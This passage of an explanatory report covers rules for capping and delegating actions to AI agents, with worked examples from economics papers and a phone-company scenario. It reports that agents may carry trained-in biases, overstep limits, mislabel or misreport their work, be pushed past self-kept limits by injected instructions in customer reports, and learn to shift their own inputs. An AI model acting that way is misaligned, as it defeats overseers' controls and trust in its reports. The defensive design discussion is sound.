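A standard treatment rule takes each person's characteristics as given. In Munro's model, the planner first announces a rule $\pi$, which sets a probability of treatment for each characteristic, and people then choose what to show. The gain from acting therefore depends on the rule:

$$\tau(\pi, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X^{\pi} = x],$$

where $X^{\pi}$ is what a person shows under rule $\pi$. A planner can't estimate the gains once and then choose a cutoff, because every cutoff comes with its own set of gains.

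Munro gives the example of a shop that earns $10 on a sale, or $5 if the customer has a coupon. Half the customers would buy without a coupon, so giving them one loses $5. The other half buy only with a coupon, and then only 75% of the time, so giving them one gains $3.75 on average. These reluctant customers always leave the product in their cart for a while. The others can do the same to get a coupon, but the inconvenience costs them the equivalent of $0 to $10, with all values equally likely.

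If the shop gives a coupon to customers with a product in their cart with probability $p$, pretending is worth $5p$ dollars, and a share $p/2$ of the customers who would buy anyway will do it. The shop's average gain per customer is

$$p\left(\tfrac12 \times 3.75 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{p}{2} \times 5\right) = 1.875\,p - 1.25\,p^2.$$

The shop gains the most at $p = 0.75$, about 70 cents per customer. At $p = 1$, when every customer with a product in the cart gets a coupon, it gains 62.5 cents. The usual cutoff rule would still choose $p = 1$, because a coupon then gains 83 cents on average among the customers who get one. But going from 75% to 100% loses money, because it attracts more customers who would have paid the full price.

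A lottery isn't always better. In another of Munro's examples, a company offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a course. The people who take the course to get the offer are those who benefit from the upgrade, so a simple cutoff remains the best rule.

Munro also used an online survey with two waves of 316 respondents to test whether people respond in this way. The survey asked how much they liked maths and included an optional equation to solve. Offering a $1 bonus, ten times the basic pay, for a correct answer raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 60%. The increase was slightly larger among people who didn't like maths (29% to 48%) than among those who did (56% to 72%).

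Suppose a planner uses the equation to find people who like maths, and treating them gains 5 points while treating anyone else loses 6. If 46% of people like maths in both waves, the gain from treating someone who answers correctly falls from about 0.84 to 0.17 once there is a bonus. In a model Munro fitted to the survey, the best rule treats only 66% of those who answer correctly. The survey shows that a reward changes what people report, but the gain of 5 and loss of 6 are assumptions, so it doesn't show that a lottery would be worthwhile in practice.

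Munro's planner has no budget. Sahoo and Wager (2022) add one in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, using the example of a college that can admit only a fixed share of applicants. Each year's applicants prepare to beat last year's cutoff, and their preparation changes this year's cutoff. The cutoff may go up and down for several years before it settles, even if the college never changes how it scores applications.

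A cap makes the phone company vulnerable to the same behaviour. Suppose type D customers want a quick answer, although staff would serve them slightly better than the agent would, and they can pass their faults off as type A. A line test always identifies type B. Each day, 100 type D customers do this if the agent acts on every report that looks like type A, but only 25 do if it acts on a quarter of those reports. The cap is 200, and this example has no follow-up reports.

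| Rule | Points per day |
|---|---|
| Act on every report that looks like type A | 700 |
| Act only on type B | 1,000 |
| Act on a quarter of the reports that look like type A, and use the rest on type B | about 1,040 |
| Tell types A and D apart with a test, then rank as usual | 1,300 |

The lottery is the best of the first three rules. It turns away three-quarters of the real type A customers to gain about 40 points, while a better test would gain 300.

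### Stable rules and best rules

A company that notices its estimates drifting will usually estimate them again from recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study where this leads if the data depend on the rule in use. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using rule $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of how badly the rule does on a case. A stable rule does best on the data that it produces itself:

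$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

The best rule is the one that does best when each rule is judged on its own data:

$$\theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who starts at 70% sees 72% heads, changes the forecast to 72%, and soon settles at about 72.2%. That forecast is stable because it matches the resulting chance of heads. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error. The chance of heads is then 72.5%, so the forecast is less accurate about that chance, but it makes the coin more lopsided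 and therefore easier to predict.

At the phone company, putting type A first is stable if each action causes half a new report. The gains in the log stay at 8 points for type A and 5 for type B, so estimating them again gives the same ranking. Yet this rule gains 800 points a day, while acting only on type B gains 1,000. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose own data can't refute it, so more data collected under this rule won't help the company. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that finding the best rule requires a comparison with the data that a different rule would have produced.

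Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable rule if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data change only a little when the rule does. Under similar conditions, every stable rule is also close to the best one. A capped ranking doesn't meet these conditions well, because when one type overtakes another in the ranking, the agent may shift a hundred actions to it at once.

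Type D customers can keep retraining from settling on one rule. In the first month, the agent acts on every report that looks like type A, but half of them are really type D, so the average gain is only 3.5 points. The company therefore moves all 200 actions to type B in the second month. Type D customers then stop pretending, and a small test on type A shows a gain of 8 again, so the company switches back in the third month. Its daily gain alternates between 700 and 1,000 points, averaging 850, whereas staying with type B would have kept it at 1,000.

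### Training that rewards changing the cases

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ask whether training can lead a system to change its own future inputs because this raises its score. Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crashes it predicts. It is bad when a news service wants accurate predictions of what its readers will click and the system instead makes the readers more predictable.

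In one of their tests, a system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The training rewards only the current round, so the system should learn not to cooperate, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a system train side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. The systems now often learned to cooperate, probably because a copy that had cooperated in the previous round was still receiving the benefit when the copies were compared. Q-learning, a common training method, failed the test in three of five runs even without population-based training.

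They also simulated a news service in which people become more interested in the topics they see and visit more often if they like what they find. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so the simulation can't show how strongly real readers would respond.

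A company can create the same incentive without training anything. Suppose the phone company tries two versions of its agent in two similar regions, each with the usual 1,000 reports a day and a cap of 200. Both versions gain 8 points on a type A report, but the first repairs the fault for good, while the second causes an average of half a new report each time. Once the number of follow-ups has settled, the logs show 1,300 points a day for the first version and 1,600 for the second. If the company keeps the version with the higher total, it keeps the second, whose true gain is only 800 points a day.

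Krueger and colleagues propose moving systems between copies of their environment, so that another system faces the consequences of each one's actions. In their tests, this brought cooperation down to near its normal level, although it stayed as high as 20% in one setting. The method didn't work well in the news simulation. If the phone company regularly swapped its two versions between the regions, both would face about the same number of follow-ups, and the careless version would lose most of its advantage in the log. But the company would still have no reason to prefer the careful version.

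### Comparing whole areas or periods

The phone company could find the true gain by comparing areas instead of single reports. The agent would act on type A reports in a random half of the areas, and staff would handle them in the rest. The company would then add up the outcomes of all reports in each half, including follow-ups, and divide the difference by the number of actions. In the example this gives 4 points, and the company doesn't have to work out which action caused which report.

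Randomising areas instead of single reports gives fewer independent comparisons, as it did when Alibaba randomised its service workers instead of single chats. If 3,000 reports come from 20 areas and the correlation between reports in the same area is only 0.02, they are about as informative as 750 independent reports. The areas also have to be separate. If the agent's changes in one area disrupt lines in the next, the areas without the agent will look worse than they should, and the company will overestimate the gain.

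The company could also alternate between periods when the agent may act on type A and periods when it may not, but the periods have to be long enough. Suppose follow-ups arrive evenly over the seven days after an action. If the company switches every week, half of the follow-ups arrive in weeks when the agent isn't acting on type A. The follow-ups then worsen results equally in both kinds of week, so the company again estimates a gain of 8 points. With four-week periods it estimates about 5, and if it also ignores the first week of each period, it gets the right answer of 4. Coding agents might need longer periods, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only half of the fixes in the first 30 days came within a week.

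Munro suggests finding the best rule when people respond to it by trying a different rule in each period. Each rule stays the same for the whole period so that people have time to notice and react. In a simulation with 2,000 people per period, this method soon came close to the best rule. But the simulation ran for 500 periods, which would take more than 40 years at one a month. In real life, a change of season between two periods could also look like an effect of the rule. Munro notes that a planner could test several rules at once on separate groups, as long as people in one group don't learn from those in another.

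### Tracing follow-ups and defining an occasion

The company could also subtract the points lost to each follow-up from the score of the action that caused it. Type A would then score 4 points, and the usual ranking would put type B first. Alternatively, the company could rank faults by points gained per action, counting follow-ups as actions. Clearing a type A fault for good takes two actions and gains 8 points, which is again 4 points per action.

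Deciding what caused what is difficult. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for later fixes in the same project that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days. They found such fixes for 22.9% of the agents' changes. People and an AI model then checked whether the later change really fixed the earlier one, which left 4.5%. A company that relied on the simple match would have blamed about five times as many changes as it should. It would also have to trace follow-ups to its staff's work in the same way, or the agent would look worse than it is. Even careful tracing takes weeks, and it would probably miss a fault that appears on another customer's line.

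Some follow-ups may be predictable. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. If the phone company found a similar pattern, it could lower the estimated gain for complicated repairs before the agent starts on them.

Tracing also depends on what counts as a new report, and the agent shouldn't decide that. A separate program could open a report when a customer makes contact and merge all contacts about the same line within seven days. The agent could add notes, but it couldn't open, split or merge reports. This rule will sometimes merge two unrelated faults, and it will treat a follow-up on the eighth day as new. It also doesn't stop customers from exaggerating. Staff could correct some of these errors, but they would often have to rely on the agent's notes to tell whether two calls were about the same fault, so they should check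 a random sample against recordings of what the customers said.

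## When the system itself chooses where to spend the cap

Even if a separate program opens and merges the reports, the agent may still pick which ones it acts on. There is good reason to let it, because the agent has read the customer's account and the history of the line, whereas a manager may see only the type of fault. But treatment rules assume that whoever picks the cases shares the planner's aim, and an AI agent may have learned a different aim in training.

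Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal (here, the phone company) lets a better-informed agent decide, but limits the agent's options because their preferences may differ. Most models of this problem rule out payments, which fits an AI system because the company can't offer it a bonus. The effect of a cap depends mainly on whether the agent is too keen on every action or only on some.

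### Too keen on everything

Suppose the agent overestimates the gain from acting on each report by 3 points. Acting on a type D report then seems to gain 2 points instead of losing 1, so without a cap the agent acts on all 1,000 reports. The company gets 2,300 points a day, 300 fewer than it could. With a cap of 700, the agent drops type D and the company gets 2,600. With a cap of 200, the agent acts on type A and half of type B, as the company would.

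To see why, write $b$ for the bias and let $d_i$ be 1 if the agent acts on report $i$. The agent maximises

$$\sum_i d_i\,(B_i + b) = \sum_i d_i B_i + b \sum_i d_i.$$

The last sum is the number of actions. If the agent uses up the cap anyway, this number is fixed, and the agent can do better only by raising the first sum, which is the company's total. The size of the bias then doesn't matter. A cap of 700 works equally well whether the agent adds 3 points or 300, whereas a charge of 3 points per action leads to the right decisions only if the bias is between 1 and 4 points.

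*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) studies caps on decisions that vary in size, such as tariffs or investments. If the agent's bias is constant, the best rule can be a ceiling on the weighted average of all the decisions, so the agent may go higher on one if it goes lower on another. According to *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), this result holds when losses grow with the square of the error and circumstances follow independent normal distributions. Frankel also finds that caps come close to the ideal more generally when there are many independent decisions. The shape of the cap determines how much of one action the agent must give up for another. Under a plain count, the agent trades all actions one for one, so a count may not handle every bias.

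A cap also cannot make an agent act more often. If the agent undervalues every action by 3 points, it acts only on types A and B, for a total of 1,800 points. Requiring exactly 700 actions would restore the 2,600 points, but like any minimum, it would force the agent to act on type D on a quiet day.

### Too keen on one type

Now suppose the agent judges types A, B and C correctly but overvalues type D by 10 points, so it expects type D to gain 9 points, more than type A. Without a cap, this agent also acts on everything and yields 2,300 points, so the company can't tell the two agents apart from their totals, even though they behave very differently under a cap.

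| Cap per day | Overvalues everything by 3 | Overvalues type D by 10 | Lottery over all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,300 | −200 | 460 |
| 300 | 1,800 | −300 | 690 |
| 700 | 2,600 | 1,700 | 1,610 |
| None | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |

A cap stops an agent from acting too often, but it can make a wrong ranking much more harmful, because the agent first drops the actions it ranks lowest, and those may be the useful ones. Type D makes up 30% of the second agent's actions without a cap, 43% with a cap of 700, and all of them with a cap of 300 or less. The company would do better to switch this agent off at any cap below 338, and better to use a lottery at any cap below about 556.

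The simplest argument for a cap is also weaker when the system chooses its own tasks. Cutting 1,000 tasks to 300 reduces the expected number of oversteps by at least 70% only if the remaining tasks are, on average, no riskier than the ones left out. An agent that prefers risky tasks could overstep as many times as before.

Hidden harm makes a wrong ranking worse. If each action does 3 points of harm that the estimates leave out, an agent that ranks correctly is worth 900 points a day with a cap of 300, but one that overvalues type D loses points at every cap. The company should turn that agent off or change how it chooses. A short trial with a lower cap would help the company tell which agent it has. When the cap drops from 1,000 to 700, the agent that ranks correctly gives up type D, and the other gives up type C.

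*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) shows how little an agent's knowledge can be worth when its bias differs from option to option. In one example, each of ten options has a 10% chance of being worth almost 1 point and is otherwise worthless. Someone who could see the values and had no bias would find a good option about 65% of the time. But the agent's bias is 1 point for the first option, 2 for the second, and so on, so it always picks the highest-numbered option on the menu, whatever the values are. The principal therefore gets a good result at most 10% of the time, whatever menu it offers.

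They also prove that a simple remedy, removing every option whose bias exceeds some threshold, gives the principal at least a third of what the best menu would give if the values are independent and the principal knows the biases. The guarantee fails if the agent has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal can't rule out. For the phone company, that could be an uncapped tool that gives the agent another way to change accounts.

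### When the agent's ranking is good enough

A company usually won't know its agent's bias. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011; journal version 2014) asks which rule does best against the worst bias the agent might have. In one example, a school doesn't know whether a teacher grades generously or harshly. The school can require that the top 10% of students get an A and the next 15% an A-minus. If the teacher thinks better students should get better grades, the teacher will rank them honestly, and being generous or harsh won't affect the grades.

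Suppose the phone company's agent acts on a report that gains 2 points and passes over one that gains 5. Swapping them would add 3 points for the company. The swap would leave the agent no worse off by its own valuation if that valuation never falls when the true gain rises. Under this condition, an honest ranking is best for both the agent and the company. An agent that adds 3 points to every gain meets the condition, and so does one that doubles every gain. The agent that overvalues type D fails it, because it ranks the type with the lowest true gain highest.

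Fixing the number of actions beforehand ignores what the agent knows about how many good cases there are today. But if the number depended on the agent's reports, an extremely eager agent would always report whatever brings it the most actions. The number would then carry no information about the day's cases, so the company might as well choose it. Frankel proves that if the possible biases include such extreme ones, no rule has a better worst case than having the agent rank the cases against a fixed list of actions. This holds for any number of decisions, even if they are related.

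The condition has to be stricter when cases arrive one at a time. Suppose the agent has one action left and is looking at a type B report. One more report will come, with a 40% chance of being type A and a 60% chance of being type C. Waiting is worth $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.4$ points on average, so the company wants the agent to act now and gain 5. An agent that values type A at 16 points, but values types B and C correctly, puts the value of waiting at 7.6 points, so it waits. It ranks the types correctly but overvalues the chance of a type A report. Frankel shows that a quota is still the best rule if both sides also agree on how to rank averages. For a yes-or-no action, it is enough that the agent's valuation is a fixed positive multiple of the true gain plus a constant.

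If actions vary in size, the company can choose between a quota, which fixes how often the agent uses each size, and a budget, which fixes only the total. For refunds, a quota might require ten refunds of $20 and five of $50, while a budget would let the agent divide $450 in any way. The budget uses more of the agent's knowledge and is the better rule if the agent's bias is constant. It works badly if the agent is biased toward giving everyone the same amount. Each account change counts as one, so the two rules are the same for account changes.

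In Frankel's example, the ideal size of each decision is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent sees three decisions at once, a ranking captures 50% of the value the agent's knowledge could add, and a budget captures 67%. If the three decisions arrive one by one, a quota captures 30.5% and a budget 38.9%. With 20 decisions seen at once, a ranking captures about 90% and a budget about 95%. So these rules need a fair number of cases to work well, and a company that lets its agent act twice a day would lose most of the value of what the agent knows.

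### Rationing what the agent reports

The company could ask the agent only to label each report and let a program decide whether to act. An eager agent might then label everything type A. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005; journal version 2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, propose fixing how often each label is used. If type A usually makes up 10% of reports, the agent has to label exactly 10% of them type A, and likewise for the other types.

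Jackson and Sonnenschein's first example is two people who vote on a series of yes-or-no questions. Each cares a lot about some questions and a little about others. With a single tied vote, both would claim to care a lot, so the tie can only be settled by tossing a coin. With two questions, one can ask each person which matters more. A person who lied would win on the minor question but lose on the major one. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked questions grows, people tell the truth on nearly all of them and the results approach the target.

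The number of reports matters because the actual share of type A reports usually differs from the quota. If reports are independent, an agent that must label one report in ten as type A would have to mislabel about 7% of them on average with 10 reports a day, but less than 1% with 1,000. On the day of the storm, with 250 type A reports and only 100 type A labels, it would have to mislabel 150.

Whether participants report honestly also depends on the target decision rule. Jackson and Sonnenschein require a rule that can't be changed to make one participant better off on average without making another worse off. Under such a rule, no participant gains by swapping its own labels. The phone company's rule may not meet this requirement given its agent's preferences. The agent that overvalues type D would gain by swapping the labels of 100 type D and 100 type A reports, and the totals would still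 match the quota.

The results also rely on knowing how common each type is. McGovern and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the principal knows the agent's preferences but not how the circumstances of the decisions are distributed or related. If the decisions are similar enough, linking them no longer helps in the worst case, and the principal can do no better than to set a separate rule for each. This makes sense because all the cases could turn out to be the same, leaving nothing to trade off. They cite a 2026 paper by Ball and Kattwinkel that takes an intermediate approach. It bounds the errors a quota causes when the number of cases is limited and the quota is slightly wrong, and shows that no other way of linking the decisions has a better guarantee.

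### Limits for an unfamiliar setting

Two papers from 2026 study a single decision of variable size when the principal doesn't know what to expect. Suppose the right refund for a complaint is between $0 and $100, and the agent always wants to pay $50 more than the company does. The company squares errors to give large ones more weight. Without randomising, it can minimise its worst-case error either by letting the agent choose freely or by paying everybody $50. Both rules can be wrong by $50, a squared error of 2,500.

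*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the limits at random does better. With probability one third, the company pays a fixed $25, and otherwise it lets the agent choose between $50 and $100. The fixed refund works well for small complaints and the free choice for large ones, so the worst average squared error falls to 1,875. The best rule lowers it to about 1,665. It always allows a default refund of about $41, never allows anything between that and about $59, and sometimes allows a range of higher refunds with randomly drawn limits. Because of the gap, the agent leaves the default only when it favors a much larger refund. The same rule is still the best if the company knows only the largest possible bias.

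*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) covers the case where the principal knows the average case but not how cases spread around it. The best rule is then a cap drawn at random and shown to the agent before it chooses. The further the agent's preferences are from the principal's, the lower the cap tends to be and the more it varies. Jia also shows that whether a fixed cap is the best rule depends on the distribution of cases. Suppose an agent chooses refunds for a company that would always like to pay $10 less than the agent would. If the agent's preferred refund is equally likely to be anything up to $100, the best rule is a cap of $80. But if the agent always prefers either $50 or $100, the company can allow only refunds of $40 and $90 and get what it wants every time, which no cap can do.

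A program can draw a random limit with no effort, so these rules are easier to use with an AI agent than with a manager. But they are mainly useful at the start. Jia points out that once the distribution is known, a random cap is no better than the best fixed one. The phone company would learn the distribution of its refunds within weeks.

### How well AI systems fit the theory

The theory works best if the bias has a known direction. The high rate of overstepping in tests suggests that agents are often too eager, but it doesn't show that they are equally eager about everything. Training on a score seems more likely to produce an uneven bias, because the score usually measures some kinds of work better than others. An agent trained to close reports would overvalue the ones that are easy to close. The agent that overvalues type D is therefore probably the more realistic of the two, though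 10 points is arbitrary.

If the company runs several agents and doesn't know how biased each one is, it could offer them a choice of terms and see which each one picks. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a sufficiently risk-averse principal, here the company, does best to give every agent the same cap rather than a choice, however the biases are distributed.

The near-ideal results also depend on having many independent cases and an agent that judges each one correctly. An AI agent makes mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Suppose three copies each misjudge 10% of reports and the company goes by the majority. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of reports. If the copies always err together, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single copy. A model can therefore repeat one mistake across a thousand decisions,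 and spreading the cap over more copies doesn't help.

The third assumption is that no single decision matters too much. Frankel allows decisions to differ in importance, but the near-ideal result holds only if each decision's share of the total importance becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows. If one report in 1,000 matters 10,000 times as much as each of the others, it makes up 91% of the day's total importance.

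A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit the damage a single action can do. With a cap of $k$ actions a day and a largest possible loss of $M$ per action, the most the company can lose in a day is $kM$. If an account change can lose at most 50 points, a cap of 200 limits the daily loss to 10,000. If a change can lose 50,000 points, even a cap of one allows a loss five times as large. And if the agent ranks the worst action first, lowering the cap from 200 to 1 blocks 199 harmless actions but still allows the worst one.

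### Weights, separate caps and independent ranking

One option is to weight the cap. If each type D action counts as two units, the agent that overvalues type D expects 4.5 points per unit from it, less than the 5 it expects from type B. With a cap of 200 units, it then acts on type A and half of type B, for 1,300 points. But with a cap of 700 units, it still prefers type D to type C and wastes 400 units on 200 type D actions. To prevent this, each type D action has to count as more than 4.5 units. The company therefore needs to know roughly how large the bias is, and it can learn this only from the agent's past choices.

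Weights are easier to use against severe actions, because the company can err on the high side when weighting them. A weight larger than the whole cap amounts to a ban.

The company could also set a separate cap for each type. If no more than 40 of the 200 actions may go to type D, the agent takes those 40, then all of type A and 60 of type B, for 1,060 points. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, finds that the principal can benefit from limits even on categories where the principal and the agent agree. At the phone company, a minimum of 100 actions on type A and 100 on type B would leave nothing for type D. The agent could not meet that minimum on a day with only 60 type A reports, and Galperti accepts that these limits distort the allocation. Galperti's *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (2015) applies similar reasoning to people who tend to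 overspend, who may want to cap their spending on particular goods even after committing to save a minimum amount.

The safest choice is to have a separate program, not the agent, rank the types by their estimated gains and send the agent only the reports it should act on. With a cap of 200, this yields 1,300 points whatever the agent's bias, but it doesn't use what only the agent knows. Suppose half of the type B reports gain 8 points and half gain 2, and only the agent can tell them apart. The program would pick type B reports at random and gain 5 points each on average.

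A combination can avoid this loss. The program allots 100 actions to type A and 100 to type B, and the agent chooses the reports within each type. It picks the better half of type B, and the company gets 1,600 points. The agent still overvalues type D, but it has no actions allotted to that type. The combination would also work if the agent overvalued every type by a different amount, since a bias that is the same for all type B reports doesn't affect the choice among them. Separate allotments therefore prevent the harm from a bias between types, which a cap can make worse. But if the agent prefers the type B faults that close fastest, the problem returns on a smaller scale within type B.

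Someone other than the agent has to determine the type for any of this to work. AI systems sometimes misreport what they have seen or done, and an agent that writes its own label can report type D as type A. A line test is better evidence than the agent's label. Checking the agent's proposals also helps, because some of the difficulty in Khodabakhsh and colleagues' model arises because the principal can't verify what an option is worth. They contrast it with earlier models in which the principal can check the chosen option and simple rules achieve at least a constant share of the ideal.

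Often, staff can rank the reports only with evidence that the agent provides. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) suggests fixing the number of approvals in advance in this case too. If staff approve exactly 200 requests a day, the agent can influence which requests they approve, but it can't get more approvals by making every request sound urgent. The paper shows that such quotas remain optimal when the decision-maker doesn't know what the other side wants or what information it could have provided. However, staff have to allow for how the agent selects its evidence, which may be hard if it writes persuasively only about type D.

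A second agent could provide a competing view. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies a principal who picks from solutions proposed by several agents. With several agents, good rules exist that don't require the principal to know how the quality of solutions is distributed, which the earlier result for a single agent did require. The phone company would need agents with different biases, because a second copy of the same model would probably propose the same type D reports. A much simpler program that uses only the type of fault and the average gain may be a better check, since there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the model.

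## Enforcing the cap and measuring what it does

A cap of 200 changes a day works only if something stops the agent after the 200th, no matter who ranks the reports. The company could write the limit into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to keep count, or it could have a separate program count the changes and block any beyond the limit.

### Limits that the model keeps for itself

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, tested instructions of this kind. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to add up the hours of somebody's after-work activities. With no limit, the answer took 258 tokens. It took 86 when the prompt asked for fewer than 50, and 157 when the prompt asked for fewer than 10. The model exceeded both limits, and the stricter one saved fewer tokens. The researchers explain that a model that can't meet a tight limit ignores it and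 goes back to reasoning at length. By contrast, limits based on the model's own estimate of how many tokens each problem needed reduced average token use by 67% and accuracy by less than 3%.

Developers have since trained models to keep to budgets. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) rewards a model for predicting a token budget before it answers and then staying within it, and cites earlier methods whose models could match a given length. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines six models under enforced limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Tighter limits lowered accuracy substantially, though models that needed few tokens to begin with tended to lose less. Without a tight limit, average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus, so the same cap could restrict some models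 much more than others.

Some products still rely on the model's cooperation. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, which the model uses to pace its work. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may overrun it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. Anthropic advises developers to combine the countdown with an enforced limit on the length of each response.

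Deliberate attacks are a stronger reason to count outside the model. An agent reads text that strangers wrote, and some of it may contain instructions. A customer of the phone company could write in a fault report that the daily limit doesn't apply to this account. That could lead an agent that keeps its own count to exceed the limit, but it wouldn't affect a separate counter that never reads the report. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that every safeguard should hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. In the design that Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Craft to Kernel*, the model likewise proposes actions, and a separate program checks each one against budgets and permissions that the model can't override.

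### Counting before the action

A separate counter can also fail, for instance if it receives the cost of a model call only after the call. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, tested such a counter and found that it overshot on average by the cost of the call that exceeded the budget. A counter can avoid this by estimating the cost beforehand and refusing any call that the remaining budget might not cover. The estimate has to be cautious, since one version tested in *Token Budgets* set aside too little for requests that involved tools. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, also lowers the maximum response length to the number of tokens left.

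Account changes are easier to count because each uses one unit of the cap, but the timing still matters. If the agent has made 199 of its 200 daily changes and two copies of it check the counter at the same moment, both will see one change left and act, bringing the total to 201. The counter should therefore deduct each change before the agent acts and restore it if the change fails.

Budgets for helpers need the same care. *Concordat* deducts a helper's budget from the agent's own, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 calls left could give a helper −50 and end up with 150. That version also kept running after the dollar budget was spent. The next version fixed both errors, but they show why a company should try to break its counter before relying on it.

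Default settings can also leave an agent without a cap. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, developers using the company's toolkit can limit an agent's spending and its turns (rounds of tool use), but neither limit is on by default. Spending by helper agents counts towards the total. If a new message is waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the count restarts for that message, so someone who keeps sending messages can keep the agent working well past the limit.

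### Hard stops, delays and unfinished work

A hard stop blocks the 201st change even if it would help a type A customer. A delay is gentler, but it doesn't limit the total by itself. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the limits on AI agents that work on software projects. One is a ten-second wait between assignments of work to agents, which still allows 8,640 assignments a day. The wait prevents bursts and gives people a little time to react.

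GitHub therefore adds hard limits. By default, one run can assign only one more agent. If each agent could start three more, five rounds would produce 363 new agents; with a limit of one, they would produce five. An agent's run also ends after 20 minutes unless the developer sets a different limit.

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Each agent and each session has separate budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, tokens and money. A circuit breaker can stop the agent before any of these run out. It hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the original problem. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a program that fails because of a faulty database, and each restart makes things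 worse. A daily cap of 200 would let this go on for a long time, but a breaker could stop it after three attempts. The paper reports no measurements, so we don't know how often such a breaker would stop useful work. A breaker also needs some sign of failure, so it would miss an agent that puts customers on the wrong tariff if nothing checks the tariff afterwards.

What happens to unfinished work depends on whether the program pauses the agent or ends the run. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a pause on Anthropic's agent platform. An agent with a 10-cent spending cap had to research a market and write a report. The platform checked the cap between requests to the model, so the agent had spent 12 cents by the time it stopped. It had made 11 tool calls and written none of the report. Its files and conversation stayed intact, so when the developer raised the cap to $5, the agent continued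 from the same point and finished at $1.83.

Ending the run would have lost the research. Wen and colleagues estimate that ending a whole session over one forbidden step wastes at least 1,400 tokens per failed attempt on a common security test. They would rather block the step, tell the agent why, and let it continue.

The phone company's program can pause partway through a report but not partway through a tariff change, so it should check the cap before the first step of a change and then allow the remaining steps.

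### Who may grant more

A cap doesn't really limit an agent that can raise it. In *Concordat*, the model can request approval, but only an approver that the application supplies can give it. That approver can be a program. On Anthropic's platform, reaching the cap can trigger an alert to what Avilla calls a supervisor process, which decides whether to raise the cap. If that process always raises it, the cap only delays the spending. Removing a cap is more serious than raising it, because a session without a cap can never get a new one, so it makes sense to let fewer people remove a cap than raise it.

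Exemptions can weaken a limit without anyone approving anything. GitHub lets a project limit how often each user can start an agent, for example to five times an hour. By default, the limit exempts everyone with permission to change the project's files, so it mainly restrains outsiders until the project's owner clears the list of exemptions. The exempt users may well be the ones who start agents most often.

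In Podala Narasimha's design, a person approves one exact action rather than raising the agent's total. The request includes who asked for the action, the reason, its exact details and a preview of the result. The approval then expires, and the agent can't use it for anything else. At the phone company, approval to change one customer's tariff wouldn't let the agent change another customer's. But staff get tired of reading requests, which Podala Narasimha calls approval fatigue. If 50 requests arrive during a storm and someone approves them all in five minutes, that person spends an average of six seconds on each.

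*BAGEN* (2026) tests agents by asking them partway through a task whether they can finish within their token limit and, if so, how many more tokens they need. Agents that forecast this well could ask for more before they run out, and staff could decide before the work stops. But an agent that is too inclined to act has an incentive to make every case sound nearly finished, so staff should compare its past forecasts with the tokens it used.

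### What to log

Podala Narasimha's design links each request to the agent's actions and any approvals, so a reviewer can follow a case from beginning to end. It also logs refused actions, because a sudden cluster of them may be an early sign of an attack.

To judge its cap, the phone company needs to log every report, including those where the agent held back. Each entry should contain the type of report, the estimated gain, the cutoff at that moment, the number of changes left and the final outcome. If someone granted an extra change, the entry should also include who granted it and how long they took. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

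### Stock exchanges that limited automated orders

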